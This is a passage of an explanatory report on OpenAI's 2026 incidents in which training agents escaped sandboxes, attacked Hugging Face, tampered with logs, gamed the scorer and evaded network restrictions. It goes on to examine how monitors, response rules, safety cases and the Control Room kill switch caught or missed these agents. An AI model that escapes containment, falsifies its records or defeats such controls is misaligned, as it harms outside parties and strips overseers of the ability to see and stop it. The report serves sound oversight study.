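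### Would the newer monitors have caught it?

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded, four-stage monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

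The 30 minutes probably run from July 9, when agents gained full control of the virtual machine that ran their sandbox. The first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on July 11, 30 hours after 22:38 on July 9. But agents had regained internet access just after midnight on July 8, and an alert then would have given more than three days' warning.

The replay also benefited from hindsight. OpenAI had already used its findings from the incident to improve the monitor's recall for its review of old training runs, and it is unclear how much of that improvement went into the system used for the replay. Still, the engineers who expanded that system knew what had happened in July. The replay is good evidence that the agents' records contained enough information for a quick alert, but it doesn't establish how many unfamiliar incidents the system would catch. OpenAI ran the test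 itself, and no independent validation has been published.

The September incident is a fairer test because it was new and happened during a live run. The alert came 12 minutes after the model first got a reply from outside. But DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* reports that OpenAI then searched its older records and found similar attempts to reach the network, some of which its monitoring had missed. One quick detection and an unknown number of misses are not enough to estimate recall.

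The replay also could not test how people would have responded. On June 27, the responders had an alert and traced it to the right evaluation, but the evaluation continued.

### Reading 70,000 messages

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, or about one every six seconds for five days. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

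The researchers also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. Reading the message board alone would have taken a person 194 hours at ten seconds per message, and the researchers spent six days at OpenAI, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Their classifier was especially poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the automated scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories. They estimate that the work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and they took no payment.

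Some of the transcripts were misleading. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found an answer. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents ran some commands that differed from the ones they appeared to run, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be true if the logs correctly record the command an agent appeared to give. A monitor that read only those logs could still be wrong about what happened on the machine, so it would need other evidence, such as network records.

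The investigation had other limits:

- It concentrated on July 7 to 13. The earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope, so the account of how staff handled the warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.
- A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts after the researchers pointed out gaps.
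- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

They also considered that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. This affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

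### The run that did not stop

On September 20, a model in reinforcement learning was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. After its search tool returned nothing useful, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

According to DonanımHaber, which takes its times from OpenAI's incident report, the chatbot first replied at 09:50. The monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a human reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34. After the first reply, the model sent the chatbot 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task. It never found the person and reported this in its answer.

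OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it did not, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", the company said, as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. An automatic stop that fails can be worse than having none, because staff may assume that a run is allowed to continue if it hasn't stopped.

| | July | September 20 |
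|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11.5 days from renewed internet access to the alert of July 19 | 12 minutes from the first outside reply |
| Decision | Up to 5 hours 34 minutes | Reviewer responded in 3 minutes; time of the decision not public |
| Enforcement | Began at 17:37 on July 19; last known checkpoint shut down on July 29 | Run ended 2 hours 29 minutes after the reviewer responded |

In July, most of the delay was in detection. In September, nearly all of it came after detection, so a more sensitive monitor would have made little difference. The published times don't show how much of the last two and a half hours went into deciding to stop the run and how much into stopping it.

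### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

In August, OpenAI had already set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. For the most severe alerts, responders then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

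Under this rule, responders need a good reason to let a run continue, whereas on June 27 staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. If that alert had counted as severe, the rule would have called for a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

In September, the top-priority alert came at 10:02, so the rule called for a pause by about 10:32. The run ended two hours after that. Responders had the authority to end the experiment, but the rule did not help while they were unsure whether to use that authority.

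How much training time the rule wastes depends on how often severe alerts are false. Suppose only one in ten is real and each false alarm stops a run for two hours. Developers would then lose 18 hours to nine false alarms for every real problem. OpenAI's pause after the July incident lasted two weeks, or 336 hours, and covered reinforcement learning on all its latest models intended for release. Avoiding one such pause would make up for the time lost to many false alarms, provided they stayed at about this rate.

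OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert, and it wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. Less urgent problems in reinforcement learning will have their own thresholds. Engineers would correct these during the run or wait until the next one, depending on the severity.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. For a training run, the argument might be that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could then stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as attempts to break out of the sandbox or tests of the monitors on known cases.

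OpenAI already had a safety case for the September run. According to the company's incident report, as quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could in fact reach the internet, and monitoring detected this on September 20 but had missed some earlier attempts. Because the assumptions were written down, it was clear which part of the argument had failed.

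On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for these documents. The Indian Express reports that they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should remove faulty tasks from the training data, use checkpoints from the run to attack its own sandbox, and have an alert system that can pause a run automatically. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested and set limits above which training may not proceed.

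The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because more capable models behave in new ways. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted whether the guidelines would be enough but thought following them fully would be a large improvement.

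By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research workload in which a model acts as an agent. It also plans to end workloads automatically if the safety case for their monitoring is inadequate, according to Help Net Security.

### Control Room

OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room, on November 9. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

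1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code asks Control Room for a unique job ID.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitor sends its ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The inference engine then refuses its requests.

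A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system caches recent permissions instead of looking up every request afresh, so a job may continue briefly on a permission that Control Room has already withdrawn. At 50 tokens a second, a model could write 1,750 tokens in that time, enough for several commands. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The 35 seconds start at the order to stop, so they exclude the time needed to detect the problem and decide what to do. If detection took 12 minutes, as it did on September 20, and the decision took the full 30 minutes, a run would continue for about 43 minutes after the first outside reply, compared with 2 hours and 44 minutes in the real case. If the monitor ordered the stop as soon as it raised the alert, the run would end less than 13 minutes after that reply.

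Control Room does not depend on the job's own code to carry out a stop. Research code changes often and varies from team to team, while the inference engines use a few standard routes that every request has to take. OpenAI's agents have also weakened monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work, which is a strong reason to put the stop outside any code they can edit. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. These checks are essential because Control Room can't stop a model that never requests its permission.

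If Control Room fails, the inference engines refuse all requests until it recovers, which prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling the service. At launch the rule applied to frontier research, with other research due to follow within days. But a fault in this one service can halt all the research the rule covers, much as a new telemetry service took down OpenAI's products in December 2024.

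CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's ordinary code may keep running after a stop, but that code gets no more output from the model. A program that an agent already started on another company's server could also keep running. Control Room would have stopped the agents from making further decisions in July, but responders would still have had to clean up the accounts and programs left behind.

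OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room, how many of those stops were false alarms, or how the system performs under different conditions.

### Pausing more than one run

After an incident, a company also has to decide whether other runs have the same weakness. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model behind that month's incident. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security and monitoring. It also paused because early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks while researchers gathered evidence from smaller runs.

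The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. It was to last until the company had closed the gap and tested the system by attacking it again. Training restarted on October 1 without live internet access, but OpenAI did not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the tests also found weaknesses in the few connections OpenAI had kept open for metrics, logging and authentication. Test agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one, so monitoring had created some of the possible ways out. The company fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It says it will keep training offline until its safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off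 internet access for frontier model training* notes that it has not described what improvements that would take.

Responders can stop a single experiment, but a pause of this size is a company-wide decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of safety leaders from across the company, assesses models and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. In August, OpenAI was still deciding who would have the authority to pause a run, isolate systems or approve a restart after a misalignment incident.

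Pausing also sets a company back if its competitors carry on. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that a company does not fall behind by being more careful. Anthropic has separately delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with security incidents.

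### Does catching misbehaviour fix its cause?

Critics argue that a model which keeps trying to get around its restrictions needs more than better monitoring. In July, thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the company for taking an earlier misaligned model offline, but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that are getting better at escaping. He argued that developers can use incidents to find the underlying problem, but that if developers only patch each failure, they are "sitting on a time bomb".

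For example, responders erased the message board by rebuilding the package server, but agents made another within three days because nothing had changed in how the models pursued their tasks. In September, the model tried to get around the network restrictions even though the reward already penalised this. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor and more often went beyond what they had authorised. Astra was not one of the models in the September pause, so the problem was not confined to one run.

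Patching can make the monitoring results look better than they should. Suppose a model has 100 harmful tendencies, of which the monitor can detect 90. If engineers remove those 90, the flags disappear, but the model still has the ten that the monitor can't detect.

OpenAI replies that monitoring is only one layer of protection. It also relies on sandboxing, on training models to behave as intended, and on controls in the surrounding systems. During training, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring. It is also working on the causes. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company is therefore expanding its use of graders that reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It is also training agents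 to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them.

Several imperfect layers can give good protection if they fail independently. For example, if agents escape in 1% of runs, monitors miss 20% of escapes, and the stop fails after 10% of alerts, then an escape goes unchecked in

0.01 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.28%

of runs. But a capable agent may defeat several layers in the same way, and then the true figure is higher. OpenAI's technical report accepts that models may attack the controls themselves. Among the 956 secrets that agents read on July 19 were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.
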